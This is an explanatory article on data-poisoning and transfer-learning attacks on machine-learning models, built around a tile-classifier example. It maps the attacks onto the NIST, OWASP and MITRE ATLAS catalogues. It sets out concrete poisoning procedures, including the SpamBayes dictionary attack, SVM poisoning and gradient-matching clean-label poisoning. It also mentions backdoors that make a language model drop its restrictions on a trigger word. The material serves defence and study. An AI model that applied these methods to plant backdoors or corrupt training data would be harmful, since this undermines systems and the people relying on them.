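# Data poisoning and transfer-learning attacks on machine learning models: types and defences

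## What are training, fine-tuning and poisoning?

In a data poisoning attack, the attacker adds or alters training data, the examples a machine learning model learns from, so that the trained model misbehaves as the attacker wants. Many developers build their own model from a pre-trained model, a general-purpose model that someone else supplies. A transfer-learning attack reaches the developer's model through the pre-trained one. Neither attack requires breaking into the victim's computers.

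A builders' merchant, for example, might buy ceramic tiles from several makers and photograph every tile on arrival. It wants software that sorts the photographs into "intact" and "cracked". It has 4,000 photographs and one engineer, who downloads a free image classifier and adapts it.

### How a model learns

An image classifier is a long formula that turns the pixel values of a photograph into a score for each category. Its parameters are the formula's adjustable numbers, and an image network typically has millions of them. The training set is the examples that the parameters have to fit, here the 4,000 photographs. Each photograph has a label, which is the category that the person who looked at the tile judged to be correct.

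The loss is a single number that measures how far the model's answers are from the labels. It rises when the model gives "intact" a high score on a photograph with the label "cracked". Gradient descent lowers the loss in small steps. At each step the computer works out, for every parameter, whether a slight increase would raise or lower the loss, and nudges the parameter the way that lowers it. With θ for the parameters, D for the training set and L for the loss, one step is

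θ ← θ − η ∇L(D, θ)

where ∇L is the list of slopes, one per parameter, and η is a small step size.

The loss adds up the errors on all the training examples, so every example affects the parameters, whoever wrote it. In *Wild Patterns Reloaded*, a survey of more than 100 papers on poisoning, Cinà, Grosse and colleagues (2022) write the poisoned training set as D′ = D ∪ D_p, where D contains the clean examples and D_p the attacker's. Ordinary training minimises the loss over D′ and has no way to separate the two.

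### Pre-training and fine-tuning

*Transfer Learning for Computer Vision Tutorial* (Chilamkurthy, 2017) quotes course notes saying that very few people train an image network from scratch, that is, from random starting values, because few have enough data. Four thousand photographs, for example, are too few to train a good one this way. People usually start instead from a network already trained on a very large collection such as ImageNet, which holds 1.2 million images in 1,000 categories. That first training is called pre-training, and training the network further on a smaller dataset is called fine-tuning. Reusing what a model has already learned is called transfer learning.

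Fine-tuning works because most of a network's layers are not specific to the old task. Cinà and colleagues split the model into a feature extractor φ, which turns a photograph into a list of useful measurements (edges, textures, shapes), and a classifier f, which turns those measurements into a category. The output for a photograph x is f(φ(x)). A network trained on a million pictures of animals and furniture already has a serviceable φ for tiles, so it needs only a new f that can recognise cracks.

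The engineer can adapt the downloaded model in two ways. In the first, described in Takhirov's *(beta) Quantized Transfer Learning for Computer Vision Tutorial*, the engineer freezes all the parameters except those of the last few layers, replaces those layers with new ones, and trains only the new layers by gradient descent. This takes little computing time, and the frozen features stay exactly as the supplier made them, including anything the supplier hid there. In the second, the engineer uses the downloaded parameters as a starting point and trains all the layers. This takes more computing time and changes φ, though training that starts from a good solution may not change it very much. Cinà and colleagues use "fine-tuning" only for the first method, but in its wider sense the term covers both.

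Developers rely on outside data and models mostly because of cost. Gathering and labelling data is slow and expensive, as Cinà and colleagues point out, and many organisations cannot afford it, so they collect data from outside sources they cannot vouch for. Others lack the computers for training and hand the whole job to a contractor. A developer who trains from scratch on collected data has to trust that data, and one who fine-tunes also has to trust the downloaded model. Outsourcing requires trusting the contractor with everything, since the contractor need never reveal which data it used. Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) warn in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a taxonomy published by the US standards agency NIST, that organisations become more vulnerable as they rely more on pre-trained models. The merchant depends on an unknown party for its pre-trained model and on the tile makers,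 who influence its photographs by choosing which tiles to ship.

### Attacks during training and attacks afterwards

Poisoning interferes with a model while it is being trained or fine-tuned, whereas evasion and privacy attacks target the finished model without changing it. In an evasion attack, the attacker slightly alters an input so that the model gets it wrong, for instance by dusting a cracked tile with powder. In a privacy attack, the attacker queries the model to learn about its training data or parameters. An evasion attack has to succeed on each input separately, but poisoning changes the model itself, and the change lasts until someone retrains or repairs it.

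A backdoor is hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular pattern, called the trigger. The attacker must plant the behaviour during training and later present an input containing the trigger. According to Vassilev and colleagues, backdoor attacks are the only ones in the literature on predictive models that need control of both training data and test data.

### How researchers describe an attacker

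Papers on poisoning usually begin by stating what the attacker wants, knows and controls, because a defence that stops one attacker may do nothing against another.

In an attack on availability, a tile maker with a grudge might try to make the merchant's classifier fail generally, rejecting good tiles until the staff switch it off. In an attack on integrity, the tile maker wants the classifier to work perfectly except that it passes the maker's own cracked tiles as intact. Security researchers also recognise privacy as a target. In 2022, Cinà and colleagues knew of no poisoning attack on privacy, but by 2025 Vassilev and colleagues listed backdoor poisoning among the privacy attacks on generative models.

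*Wild Patterns* (Biggio and Roli, 2017) lists four things an attacker might know about a model, namely its training data, features, learning algorithm and trained parameters. A white-box attacker knows all four. Few real attackers do, but assuming so gives a worst-case estimate of the damage. A grey-box attacker knows some of them. For example, the publisher of the merchant's pre-trained model knows every parameter in the download but has never seen the tile photographs. A black-box attacker knows little or nothing about them, but may be able to send the model queries. Biggio and Roli doubt that any attacker is completely ignorant, since someone trying to fool an animal classifier knows at least that it was trained on pictures of animals.

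Attackers who lack full knowledge of the target model can train a surrogate on similar data, prepare the attack against it and hope that the attack also works on the target. Researchers call an attack's tendency to work across models transferability, which is different from transfer learning. Cinà and colleagues class surrogate attacks as "black-box", while Biggio and Roli class many of them as "grey-box", so it is worth checking what the attacker in a given paper knows.

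What the attacker controls matters most in practice. Vassilev and colleagues also count query access as a capability, but the examples below cover only the capabilities relevant to poisoning, as they apply in the merchant's case.

| The attacker controls | In the merchant's case |
|---|---|
| Training data | Some of the 4,000 photographs show tiles that the attacker prepared |
| Labels | The attacker also decides whether those photographs count as "intact" or "cracked" |
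| Model | The attacker wrote or altered the parameters in the downloaded file |
| Source code | The attacker altered the training program or a library that it uses |
| Test inputs | The attacker can mark the tiles that the finished classifier will see |

An attacker who controls training data often doesn't control its labels. The tile maker can choose which tiles to ship, but the merchant's staff decide which ones count as cracked. An attacker in that position has to use clean-label poisoning, in which every altered example still has a label that looks correct. Model poisoning involves changing a model's parameters directly, or the updates that form them, and doesn't require any bad data.

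### Three measures, and the trouble with accuracy

The poisoning rate is the share of the training data that the attacker controls. If 40 of the merchant's 4,000 photographs come from the attacker, the rate is 1%. The attack success rate is the share of attempts in which the poisoned model does what the attacker wanted. Clean accuracy is the model's accuracy on ordinary inputs, without a trigger.

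Suppose the engineer tests the finished classifier on 500 ordinary photographs that were set aside, and it gets 485 right, a clean accuracy of 97%. Suppose also that a small ink mark in one corner makes the classifier pass a cracked tile 95 times in 100. None of the test photographs shows the mark, so the backdoor never activates during the test and doesn't lower the clean accuracy. Poisoning aimed at a single tile is about as hard to detect. Even if the test included that tile, it would change the result for only one photograph in 500, or 0.2 percentage points of accuracy.

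Cinà and colleagues note that a malicious contractor must return a model with high accuracy, because the customer would otherwise detect the problem when validating it. An honest contractor and a competent malicious one will therefore both deliver 97% accuracy, so the customer cannot easily use that figure to tell them apart.

Testing accuracy on clean data does catch cruder attacks. Availability poisoning usually shows up in the standard metrics, as Vassilev and colleagues observe, because damaging those metrics is more or less the aim. One exception is the "sponge" poisoning described by Cinà and colleagues, which makes a model slower to answer rather than less accurate. Accuracy can also mislead when someone uses it to choose between models. Biggio and Roli sketch two hypothetical classifiers, and the one that is more accurate on ordinary inputs does worse as an attack grows stronger,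 so a buyer who looked only at clean accuracy would pick the more vulnerable model.

### The first poisoning attacks

Biggio and Roli trace the study of attacks on machine learning to 2004, when researchers showed that a few changes to the wording of spam could get it past a filter that was already trained. Poisoning followed in 2006, in network security. A worm is a program that copies itself from one computer to the next. Defenders block it by its signature, a pattern of bytes that all its copies share. Polygraph, a research system, derived these signatures automatically from suspicious network traffic.

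Perdisci, Dagon and colleagues (2006), in *Misleading Worm Signature Generators Using Deliberate Noise Injection*, simulated a worm that sends a decoy with each copy of itself. The decoy ends up in the same pool as the copy and shares some random bytes with it, but lacks the bytes the worm needs to function. Polygraph groups similar traffic before extracting a signature, so it tended to pair each copy with its decoy and build the signature from the wrong bytes.

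Polygraph's designers had reported that it could cope with a pool in which 80% of the traffic was irrelevant. Perdisci and colleagues claimed that 50%, or one decoy per copy, was enough to defeat it if the noise was deliberate. Their results only partly support this. Polygraph produced three types of signature, and with one decoy per copy all three failed in 44.4% of runs in one set-up and 20% in another. With two decoys per copy, a noise level of two thirds, the figures rose to 62.2% and 85%. The researchers also had to write their own version of Polygraph because its software was not public. Still, their main finding looks right that a learner which tolerates a lot of accidental error may tolerate much less deliberate error.

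Spam filters came next. Nelson, Barreno and colleagues, in *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter*, work that Vassilev and colleagues date to 2008, attacked SpamBayes, a filter with over 700,000 downloads. SpamBayes gives each word w a raw spam score

P(w) = N_H N_S(w) / (N_H N_S(w) + N_S N_H(w))

where N_S and N_H are the numbers of spam and legitimate emails in the training set, and N_S(w) and N_H(w) are the numbers of each that contain the word. The attacker sends emails stuffed with an entire English dictionary. The filter trains on them as spam, which they are, so every label is correct. But N_S(w) has gone up for every ordinary word. Take a word that occurs in 50 of 5,000 legitimate emails and 5 of 5,000 spam emails. Its score is 0.09. After 101 dictionary emails it is 0.68, and the filter now counts the word as a sign of spam.

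In the experiments, those 101 emails, 1% of a training set of about 10,000, were enough to make the filter useless to most people. A poisoning rate counted in messages somewhat understates the amount of poisoned data, as Nelson and colleagues acknowledge, because dictionary emails are very long. At 2% of the messages, they contained between six and seven times as many words as all the original mail combined.

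Vassilev and colleagues class this attack as white-box, which is hard to reconcile with the dictionary version, where the attacker may know nothing about the victim's mail except the language. A second version does need inside knowledge. For example, a contractor who wants a rival's bid to disappear sends spam full of words that the bid is likely to contain, such as the rival's name and products. When the attacker had good information about the email, this blocked it 90% of the time. When the attacker could guess only 30% of the words, the filter still stopped classifying 60% of the targeted emails as legitimate after 300 attack emails were added to an inbox of 5,000. Nelson and colleagues counted this as an attack on availability because legitimate mail went missing, but under the definitions of Vassilev and colleagues, an attack on a few chosen inputs violates integrity.

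## How do security frameworks classify these attacks?

A security framework is a shared catalogue of attacks that gives each one a name, a definition and usually a number. If the merchant's engineer found and reported a backdoor in the tile classifier, the model's publisher, the insurer and the auditor might well use different names for it, and then they couldn't compare the case with others. Vassilev and colleagues acknowledge "notable differences in terminology" between the communities that work on machine learning security, and they wrote the NIST taxonomy partly to narrow them.

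OWASP, a non-profit foundation for software security, also publishes "top ten" lists of risks. MITRE, a non-profit that runs research centres for the US government, maintains ATLAS, a catalogue of the methods attackers use against AI systems. NIST sorts attacks mainly by the harm the attacker intends, OWASP by kind of risk, and MITRE by what the attacker does at each step. The same attack can therefore clearly match a single entry in one catalogue but half a dozen in another.

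### NIST: the attacker's goal

Vassilev and colleagues separate predictive AI, such as the tile classifier, from generative AI, which produces text or images. Within each, they group attacks by what the attacker wants to damage and give each group an identifier. NISTAML.01 covers attacks on availability, .02 attacks on integrity, .03 attacks on privacy, and .05 attacks through the supply chain, meaning the outside suppliers of data, models and software. Generative AI also has .04, misuse, for attackers who want a model to produce what its owner has forbidden.

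The main poisoning classes for predictive AI are these:

- Availability poisoning (NISTAML.013) makes the model worse on all inputs indiscriminately.
- Targeted poisoning (.024) changes the prediction on a small number of chosen inputs.
- Backdoor poisoning (.023) covers attacks that plant a backdoor.
- Model poisoning is .011 if the attacker wants to damage availability and .026 if the target is integrity.
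- Supply-chain model poisoning (.051) covers tampered models, or parts of models, that come from a supplier.

Clean-label attacks have numbers of their own, .021 for backdoors and .012 for other poisoning.

Some NISTAML identifiers are used inconsistently. The index calls NISTAML.013 "Data Poisoning", but the body uses it for the chapter on availability poisoning, and for generative AI the index also lists it under integrity. If an incident report on a chatbot cited only "NISTAML.013", the reader would not know whether the model had become worse at everything or only wrong about certain subjects. The index lists NISTAML.037 among the privacy attacks, but the body uses it for a passage on poisoning during training.

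Some attacks also fall between the classes. In subpopulation poisoning, the attacker targets every input of a certain kind, such as all blue glazed tiles. Vassilev and colleagues classify this as targeted poisoning, although if the group is large enough, the effect would be hard to distinguish from general degradation. They also describe an attack on intrusion detectors in industrial plants. Operators often retrain these detectors on data from the running plant, so an attacker can feed in signals like those of a corrupted sensor until the detector classifies them as normal and misses the real attack. Vassilev and colleagues call this an attack on availability, but by their own definitions it looks more like one on integrity, since the detector keeps running and makes the mistake the attacker wanted.

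Poisoned training data can also teach a generative language model to drop its restrictions whenever a user types a certain word. The attacker's purpose is misuse, but the index lists only prompt injection (malicious instructions in the model's input) under misuse. Anyone reporting the attack therefore has to use the number for backdoor poisoning and explain the purpose in words.

NIST's taxonomy has no class for transfer-learning attacks. Vassilev and colleagues classify latent backdoors, which are designed to survive retraining of a model's last few layers, as backdoor poisoning. They discuss malicious pre-trained models under supply-chain attacks, mostly in the part on generative AI, where they warn that a backdoor can persist after the customer fine-tunes the model. If an attacker studied a clean public model to fool other models built on it, that would count as evasion, because the attacker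 changes only the test input.

### OWASP: lists of risks

OWASP (2023) published its *Machine Learning Security Top 10* as a draft. Five of the ten entries relate to poisoning: data poisoning (ML02), supply-chain attacks (ML06), transfer-learning attacks (ML07), model skewing (ML08) and model poisoning (ML10). Model skewing means shifting the balance of the training data. Each entry includes a description, advice on prevention, risk factors and example scenarios.

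OWASP is unusual in giving transfer learning its own entry, ML07, so a developer who fine-tunes downloaded models can see immediately that the practice carries a risk. But ML07 overlaps with ML06 and ML10. A pre-trained model with a backdoor in its parameters fits all three, because the title of ML10 refers to how the model changed, the title of ML06 to where it came from, and the title of ML07 to what the victim did with it. A company that counted its incidents by OWASP number could count this one three times, or file it differently depending on who filled in the form. Model skewing has a similar problem, because an attacker who shifts the balance of the training data has to insert or modify examples, which Vassilev and colleagues would call data poisoning.

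FINOS, a foundation for open-source software in finance, maintains an AI governance framework, and its *OWASP ML Security Top 10* still uses the OWASP draft's 2023 identifiers for ML02, ML06 and ML07. But ML06 is titled "AI Supply Chain Attacks" in the draft and "ML Supply Chain Attacks" in the FINOS version, so citing the number is safer.

OWASP keeps a separate Top 10 for applications built on large language models, the kind of model behind chatbots. Its 2025 edition puts data poisoning and model poisoning in a single entry, LLM04, lists the supply chain as LLM03, and has no entry for transfer learning. Combining the two kinds of poisoning makes some sense, because a developer who finds a backdoor in a downloaded language model usually can't tell whether somebody edited the parameters or trained the model on bad text.

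The AI Exchange, OWASP's online guide to AI security, groups threats by when they arise. Its *Development-time threats* puts data poisoning and supply-chain attacks alongside leaks of data and intellectual property, because all of them can happen while a team is preparing data and training a model. Data scientists typically do this work outside their company's ordinary software development environment, which gives attackers another target. At the merchant's, that separate environment might be one engineer's laptop with 4,000 photographs on it. Grouping threats this way helps a company decide who should guard against them, but it doesn't distinguish a model that fails generally from one with a backdoor.

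### MITRE ATLAS: the attacker's steps

MITRE's *ATLAS* (2026) is organised like ATT&CK, MITRE's catalogue of conventional hacking methods, and many of its entries refer to an ATT&CK counterpart. In both, a tactic is what the attacker is trying to achieve at a given stage, such as getting into the system, and a technique is a way of achieving it. Poisoning can serve more than one tactic. According to MITRE, attackers may poison the target model to prepare an attack, or leave poisoned data and manipulated models behind to keep their access to a system.

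In the edition of July 2026, four techniques matter most here. The full identifiers begin with "AML."

- Training Data Poisoning (T0020) means adding, removing or altering examples, labels or feedback that someone will use to train or fine-tune a model.
- Manipulate AI Model (T0018) has separate sub-entries for poisoning the model (.000), changing its architecture (.001), embedding malware in the file (.002) and altering the bundled instructions that assemble a language model's input (.003).
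- AI Supply Chain Compromise (T0010) covers hardware, software, data (.002), models (.003) and several other components.
- Publish Poisoned AI Artifacts (T0115) covers datasets (.000), models (.001) and the tools that AI agents use (.002).

The sub-entry on supplied models, T0010.003, comes close to describing a transfer-learning attack, though it does not use that name. According to MITRE, organisations that rely on open-source models most commonly download them as a base and fine-tune them on a smaller, private dataset.

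MITRE also grades the evidence for each technique as "Feasible", "Demonstrated" or "Realized", from lowest to highest. MITRE's *Updates* (2025) defines "Feasible" as shown to work in a research or academic setting. In July 2026, both Training Data Poisoning and the compromise of supplied models were graded Realized. The entry on supplied models covers both malware and poisoning, which the sub-entries of T0018 grade separately. Embedding malware in a model file is Realized, but poisoning the model so that it behaves differently is only Demonstrated. The higher grade for supplied models may therefore rest largely on malware, and does not necessarily show that backdoored models are an established threat in the wild. Similarly, data poisoning in general is Realized, but publishing a poisoned dataset is only Demonstrated.

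These identifiers go out of date quickly. ATLAS now has monthly releases, according to MITRE's *Secure AI v2 release* (2026), and T0020 used to have a different name and a narrower definition. D3FEND, MITRE's catalogue of defensive techniques, reproduces the older text as *Poison Training Data*. That text describes a backdoor, in which the attacker embeds a vulnerability that a trigger activates later. The dictionary attack on the SpamBayes filter had no trigger, so it would have fitted badly. It fits the July 2026 definition, which also covers targeted errors and general loss of performance.

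MITRE ATLAS used to classify publishing a poisoned dataset as T0019, *Publish Poisoned Datasets*. The July edition has no T0019 and covers the subject in T0115.000, but D3FEND still listed the old entry in August. T0020 has also been renamed, but the ATLAS entry on compromised data still uses its old name. Citations of ATLAS numbers should therefore include the edition.

The NIST classes describe harm to a model, but one MITRE ATLAS entry, *Erode Dataset Integrity* (T0059), describes harm to the dataset itself. It covers attackers who corrupt part of a dataset to make it less useful, so that people stop trusting it or waste time correcting it. For example, if everyone stopped using a public collection of tile photographs because some were corrupted, its owner would suffer a loss even if no one had trained a model on the corrupted photographs.

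### How the numbers correspond

Because the catalogues divide attacks along different lines, the matches below are approximate. The OWASP numbers beginning with LLM apply only to language models.

| Attack | NIST (NISTAML) | OWASP | MITRE ATLAS, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoned data makes the model worse in general | .013, or .012 if clean-label | ML02, LLM04 | T0020 |
| Poisoned data changes a few chosen outputs | .024, or .012 if clean-label | ML02, LLM04 | T0020 |
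| Poisoned data plants a backdoor | .023, or .021 if clean-label | ML02, LLM04 | T0020, then T0043.004 when the attacker shows the trigger |
| The attacker changes the parameters directly | .011 or .026, depending on the goal | ML10, LLM04 | T0018.000 |
| The attacker publishes a poisoned dataset | Depends on what the poison does | ML02, ML06, LLM03, LLM04 | T0115.000, T0010.002 |
| The attacker publishes a tampered pre-trained model for others to fine-tune | .051, with .023 for a backdoor | ML06, ML07, ML10, LLM03, LLM04 | T0018.000, T0115.001, T0010.003 |

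NIST divides poisoned data most finely, into five numbered classes, while OWASP (ML02) and MITRE ATLAS (T0020) each use a single entry for all of it. ATLAS divides delivery methods most finely. The NIST classes are probably more useful to a team investigating why a model misbehaves, but a team investigating how the poison got in would do better with ATLAS.

### One backdoored model under each scheme

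Suppose an attacker publishes a free image classifier with a backdoor in its parameters. The merchant's engineer downloads it, fine-tunes it on 4,000 clean photographs and deploys it. The backdoor survives fine-tuning, so the attacker can get cracked tiles past the classifier by marking them with ink.

Under the NIST scheme, the attack is an integrity violation. The best single identifier is NISTAML.051, because the tampered model came from a supplier. NISTAML.023 describes what the model does. NISTAML.026 would also be defensible, because the attacker changed parameters to cause an integrity violation.

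The case exposes a weakness in the NIST rule that a backdoor attack needs control of both training data and test data. This attacker never touched the merchant's photographs, but controlled the model instead of the training data. Vassilev and colleagues allow for a similar exception elsewhere, noting that an attacker can plant a backdoor through the source code when the victim outsources training.

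In the OWASP draft, ML07 fits this case best, though ML06 and ML10 also apply for the reasons above. The list for language models doesn't cover a tile classifier, but if the download had been a language model, the case would come under LLM03 and LLM04. The AI Exchange classifies the attack as a development-time threat, even though the damage appears only once the classifier is in use.

MITRE has no single entry for the whole affair. An analyst would record it as a sequence:

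1. The attacker poisons the model (T0018.000).
2. The attacker uploads it to a public repository (T0115.001).
3. The engineer downloads it and uses it as the base for fine-tuning (T0010.003).
4. The engineer runs it, which MITRE calls user execution of an unsafe AI artifact (T0011.000). Since July 2026 the definition has stated that the file needn't exploit any software flaw.
5. The attacker puts the ink mark on a cracked tile (T0043.004, Insert Backdoor Trigger).
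6. The classifier passes the tile (T0015, Evade AI Model) and the merchant pays for broken goods (T0048.000, Financial Harm).

The sequence is long, but it shows the merchant where someone could have stopped the attack. It would work less well for a chatbot because MITRE marks Insert Backdoor Trigger as applying only to predictive AI. The entry therefore doesn't formally cover a phrase that someone types into a backdoored language model.

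The classification also depends on facts that the merchant may never learn. Suppose an honest publisher had trained the model on pictures from the web, some of which an attacker had poisoned. The merchant would have the same backdoored file, but the attack would begin with data poisoning (ML02 or T0020), and the publisher would also be a victim. NISTAML.051 would fit less well, since the examples that Vassilev and colleagues give for generative AI involve attackers who offer malicious models themselves.

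### Where the definitions conflict

The term "model poisoning" causes the most confusion. In the NIST taxonomy, Vassilev and colleagues define it as an attack in which the adversary controls the model and its parameters. MITRE also counts training a model on poisoned data as model poisoning, which sounds like data poisoning. The NIST taxonomy contains a similar example. In the TrojNN attack, the attacker works out a suitable trigger from a trained network and then retrains the network on outside data containing that trigger. Vassilev and colleagues class this as model poisoning even though it depends on poisoned data.

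The definitions are easier to reconcile by asking who ran the training. An attack is data poisoning if the victim trains on the attacker's examples, and model poisoning if the attacker does the training and hands over the resulting parameters. The same test works for federated learning, in which many participants train a shared model by sending updates to a central server. A malicious participant computes its own update, so Vassilev and colleagues count a poisoned update as model poisoning.

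The test fails for attacks that change neither data nor parameters. A network's architecture, the way its layers connect, can itself contain a backdoor. Vassilev and colleagues classify this as backdoor poisoning, while MITRE gives it a separate number, T0018.001. In the Dropout Attack, an attacker manipulates the random choices that training software makes so that the model becomes worse at recognising certain categories, even if the training data is clean. Vassilev and colleagues classify this attack as supply-chain model poisoning, apparently because the attacker would need access to the training software.

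The catalogues also disagree about how much belongs to the supply chain. The NIST index lists only model poisoning under that heading, although the chapter on generative AI also discusses poisoned data under it. MITRE includes data and the outside firms that companies hire to label it. If such a firm deliberately mislabelled the merchant's photographs, MITRE's catalogue would class this as a supply-chain compromise. An analyst using the NIST index would probably choose a number based on the effect on the classifier, and that number would not show that a contractor was responsible.

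Vassilev and colleagues describe supply-chain model poisoning as suppliers adding malicious code to models. MITRE separates malicious code from poisoned parameters, which seems the better choice. Malicious code in a model file can attack the computer that opens it, whereas a backdoor in the parameters doesn't harm the computer but makes the model give wrong answers. Vassilev and colleagues warn that conventional scanning isn't enough to detect poisoned models. If the merchant's security team heard only that the download had suffered "supply-chain model poisoning", it might run a virus scan, find nothing and put the classifier back into service.

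### Transferability is not transfer learning

The terms "transfer-learning attack" and "transferability" are easy to confuse in all of these schemes. A transfer-learning attack passes through a pre-trained model and works only if the victim has built on that model. An attack that relies on transferability can work even if the victim's model was not built on the model used to craft the attack and shares no parameters with it.

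MITRE lists the use of surrogate models for evasion as Black-Box Transfer (T0043.002). This often works because models trained for similar tasks tend to make similar mistakes. Vassilev and colleagues cite several papers that found that different models learn overlapping boundaries between categories. They also cite Demontis and colleagues, who found that whether an attack transfers depends mainly on the target's own vulnerability and the surrogate's complexity.

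In the merchant's case, a tile maker might train its own crack detector, find a pattern of powder that fools it, and dust its cracked tiles in that pattern. The same pattern could fool the merchant's classifier, even if the engineer had trained it from scratch without downloading anything. Training from scratch would, however, protect the merchant completely against a backdoor in someone else's pre-trained model. A company that confuses the two terms could therefore pay for the wrong protection.

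An attack can use both transfer learning and transferability. Vassilev and colleagues describe ConvexPolytope and BullseyePolytope, methods in which the attacker prepares clean-label poison against a group of models at once so that it is more likely to work on one the attacker has never seen. They discuss these alongside attacks on fine-tuning data. If the victim fine-tunes a public model on that poison, the victim is using transfer learning while the attacker relies on transferability. The pre-trained model may be clean, so the NIST scheme classifies this as targeted poisoning, NISTAML.024, and assigns it no supply-chain number.

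## What can poisoned training data make a model do?

Poisoned training data can make a model perform worse overall (availability poisoning), give wrong outputs for a few chosen inputs (targeted poisoning), or give wrong outputs whenever a trigger appears in the input (backdoor poisoning). These attacks differ a good deal in what the attacker has to control, and even more in how soon the victim is likely to notice.

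### Making a model worse in general

Take a spam filter that gives every email a score and sets its threshold midway between the average score of the good emails and the average score of the spam. It trains on 100 good emails with an average of 2 and 100 spam emails with an average of 8, so the threshold is 5. An attacker then gets 25 more emails into the training set, each with a score of 12 and the label "good". The average for good emails becomes

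(100 × 2 + 25 × 12) / 125 = 4

and the threshold moves to 6. Spam that scores between 5 and 6 now passes. The attacker supplied 25 of the 225 emails, a poisoning rate of 11%.

A single email with a score of 204 would have done the same, because one sufficiently extreme value can shift an average by any amount. But the filter's scores may be capped, and anyone checking the training data would probably notice a 204 sooner than a handful of 12s.

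Choosing the best poison means solving one problem inside another. The attacker picks the poisoned examples D_p that maximise some objective A, such as the number of errors on ordinary email, knowing that the victim will then train on them:

maximise A(θ*) over D_p, where θ* minimises L(D ∪ D_p, θ)

Here D is the clean data, L is the training loss and θ* is the victim's final set of parameters. Researchers call this a bilevel, or two-level, problem. For the spam filter, the inner level is one line of arithmetic, so the attacker can try different scores. For a neural network, every change to the poison changes the outcome of a long training run. Attackers approximate the solution because, as Geiping, Fowl and colleagues (2020) point out in *Witches' Brew*, an exact one would require tracing the effect of each pixel back through the whole of training, which is not feasible for deep networks.

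The crudest approach is label flipping, where the attacker changes the examples' labels but not the examples themselves. If the attacker relabelled ten average spam emails as good, the filter's threshold would rise from 5 to about 5.27. Label flipping needs no knowledge of the model, but Vassilev and colleagues warn that damaging a model's overall accuracy may take a large percentage of poisoned examples. The attack is more efficient if the attacker chooses carefully which labels to flip. *A Survey on Resilient Machine Learning* (2017) describes how Xiao and Eckert used optimisation to search for the flips that raise the error most.

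Biggio, Nelson and Laskov (2012), in *Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines*, went further and optimised the example itself. A support vector machine separates two categories with a boundary that leaves as wide a gap as possible between them. Only the examples on the edge of the gap, inside it or on the wrong side of it determine where the boundary goes, so one badly placed example can shift it a long way. The attack has four steps:

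1. The attacker copies an example from one category and gives it the label of the other.
2. The attacker trains the machine with this example included and measures the loss on a separate set of data.
3. The attacker calculates which small change to the example would raise that loss fastest, and makes the change.
4. The attacker repeats steps 2 and 3 until the loss stops rising appreciably.

Step 3 works because the boundary moves smoothly as the example moves, as long as the same training examples still determine the boundary. The attacker can therefore use a formula to calculate the slope of the outer problem's objective, and update the trained machine after each step instead of retraining it from scratch.

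Biggio and colleagues tried this on pairs of handwritten digits, such as 7 and 1, with 100 training images. In the runs they present, a single poisoned image raised the error rate from 2–5% to 15–20%. Each run began with an ordinary mislabelled digit, and optimising that image raised the error well above its starting level, so most of the damage came from the optimisation. The poisoned 7, which was labelled as a 1, also came to look more like a 1.

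These figures are for very small training sets, in which one image is about 1% of the data, and the results varied a lot when the researchers repeated the experiment on other random samples. The attacker also knew all the training data, which Biggio and colleagues concede is generally unrealistic, though they suggest an attacker could use similar data instead.

It is harder to lower the overall accuracy of a large neural network by poisoning its training data. Turner, Tsipras and Mądry (2019), in *Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks*, note that such attacks tend to be confined to simpler models, because a network with enough parameters can memorise the poisoned examples and still get the ordinary ones right. Vassilev and colleagues, however, list some later attacks on neural networks, including one that trains a second model to generate damaging noise for the training images while leaving their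 labels correct.

Models that keep learning after deployment are probably the most exposed to availability poisoning. *Security Evaluation of Support Vector Machines in Adversarial Environments* (2014) highlights classifiers that retrain on data collected during use, especially with little or no human labelling. If the merchant's engineer retrained the tile classifier every month on new deliveries, using the classifier's own answers as labels, a tile maker could make it a little less accurate with each shipment.

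### Changing the answer for one input

Suppose instead that the tile maker wants the classifier to pass one photograph of a cracked tile. If the tile maker controlled the labels, it could add that photograph to the training set with the label "intact", and the network would very likely learn the wrong answer. But the merchant's staff assign the labels, so the tile maker has to use clean-label poisoning.

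Geiping and colleagues do this by gradient matching. If the photograph of the cracked tile were in the training set with the label "intact", gradient descent would use its list of slopes, or gradient, g_t, to adjust the parameters. The attacker can't include that photograph, but can alter some photographs of intact tiles, too slightly for anyone to notice, until the combined gradient of the altered photographs, g_p, points the same way as g_t. When the victim trains on them, the parameters move much as if the mislabelled photograph had been in the training set.

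The attacker measures the mismatch between the two gradients by

B = 1 − (g_t · g_p) / (‖g_t‖ ‖g_p‖)

The fraction is 1 when the gradients point in exactly the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles, so the attacker tries to make B as small as possible. Geiping and colleagues match only the directions because the lengths of the gradients vary enormously during training. The procedure is as follows:

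1. The attacker trains a clean network and keeps its parameters fixed.
2. The attacker selects a small number of training images from the category that the target should wrongly receive.
3. The attacker adjusts their pixels in small steps that lower B, without moving any pixel beyond a set limit.
4. At each step the attacker randomly shifts, crops or mirrors the images, because many developers do this to their training data and the poison has to survive it. The practice is called data augmentation.
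5. The attacker repeats the process from several random starting points and keeps the set of images with the lowest B.

The main experiments assume an attacker who knows the architecture of the victim's network but not its random starting parameters. The attack's success is rather surprising because the attacker aligns the gradients for one set of parameters, while the victim's network passes through thousands of others during training. Geiping and colleagues adapt a classical theorem about gradient descent to explain it. If the gradients are well enough aligned and the training steps are small enough, lowering the ordinary loss also lowers the attacker's. But the theorem applies only if the alignment holds along the victim's path, and the attacker has optimised it at only one point, so the evidence that the attack works comes mainly from experiments.

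In one of those experiments, Geiping and colleagues altered 0.1% of the ImageNet training images (about 1,200) and compromised a standard network trained from scratch. No pixel changed by more than 8 of its 255 brightness levels. By their estimate, their gradient-matching attack needs one trained network and computing roughly equal to one further pass through the training data, whereas an earlier method called MetaPoison required the equivalent of 8,893 passes.

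### Changing the answers for a whole group

Gradient matching targets one photograph, so it is of limited use to a tile maker who ships thousands of tiles. Subpopulation poisoning targets a whole group. According to Vassilev and colleagues, Jagielski and colleagues designed attacks in which the group is either all examples that share certain features, such as blue glazed tiles, or a cluster of examples that a model represents in similar ways. For text and tables, the attacker adds examples from the group with false labels, while for images, the attacker adjusts the examples by following gradients, as in the attacks above.

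The attack carries over to members of the group that the attacker has never seen, and it requires little knowledge of the victim's model. The amount of poison needed depends on the size of the group, so attacking a small group takes little. An attack on a small group is also easy to overlook. If 10 of the merchant's 500 test photographs show blue glazed tiles and five of those tiles are cracked, a classifier that starts passing all five only falls from 97% to 96% accuracy. The engineer could easily attribute that drop to chance. Testing the blue tiles separately would reveal the problem at once, but the engineer would have to guess which group the attacker chose. Vassilev and colleagues add that Jagielski and colleagues proved an impossibility result about defending against these attacks.

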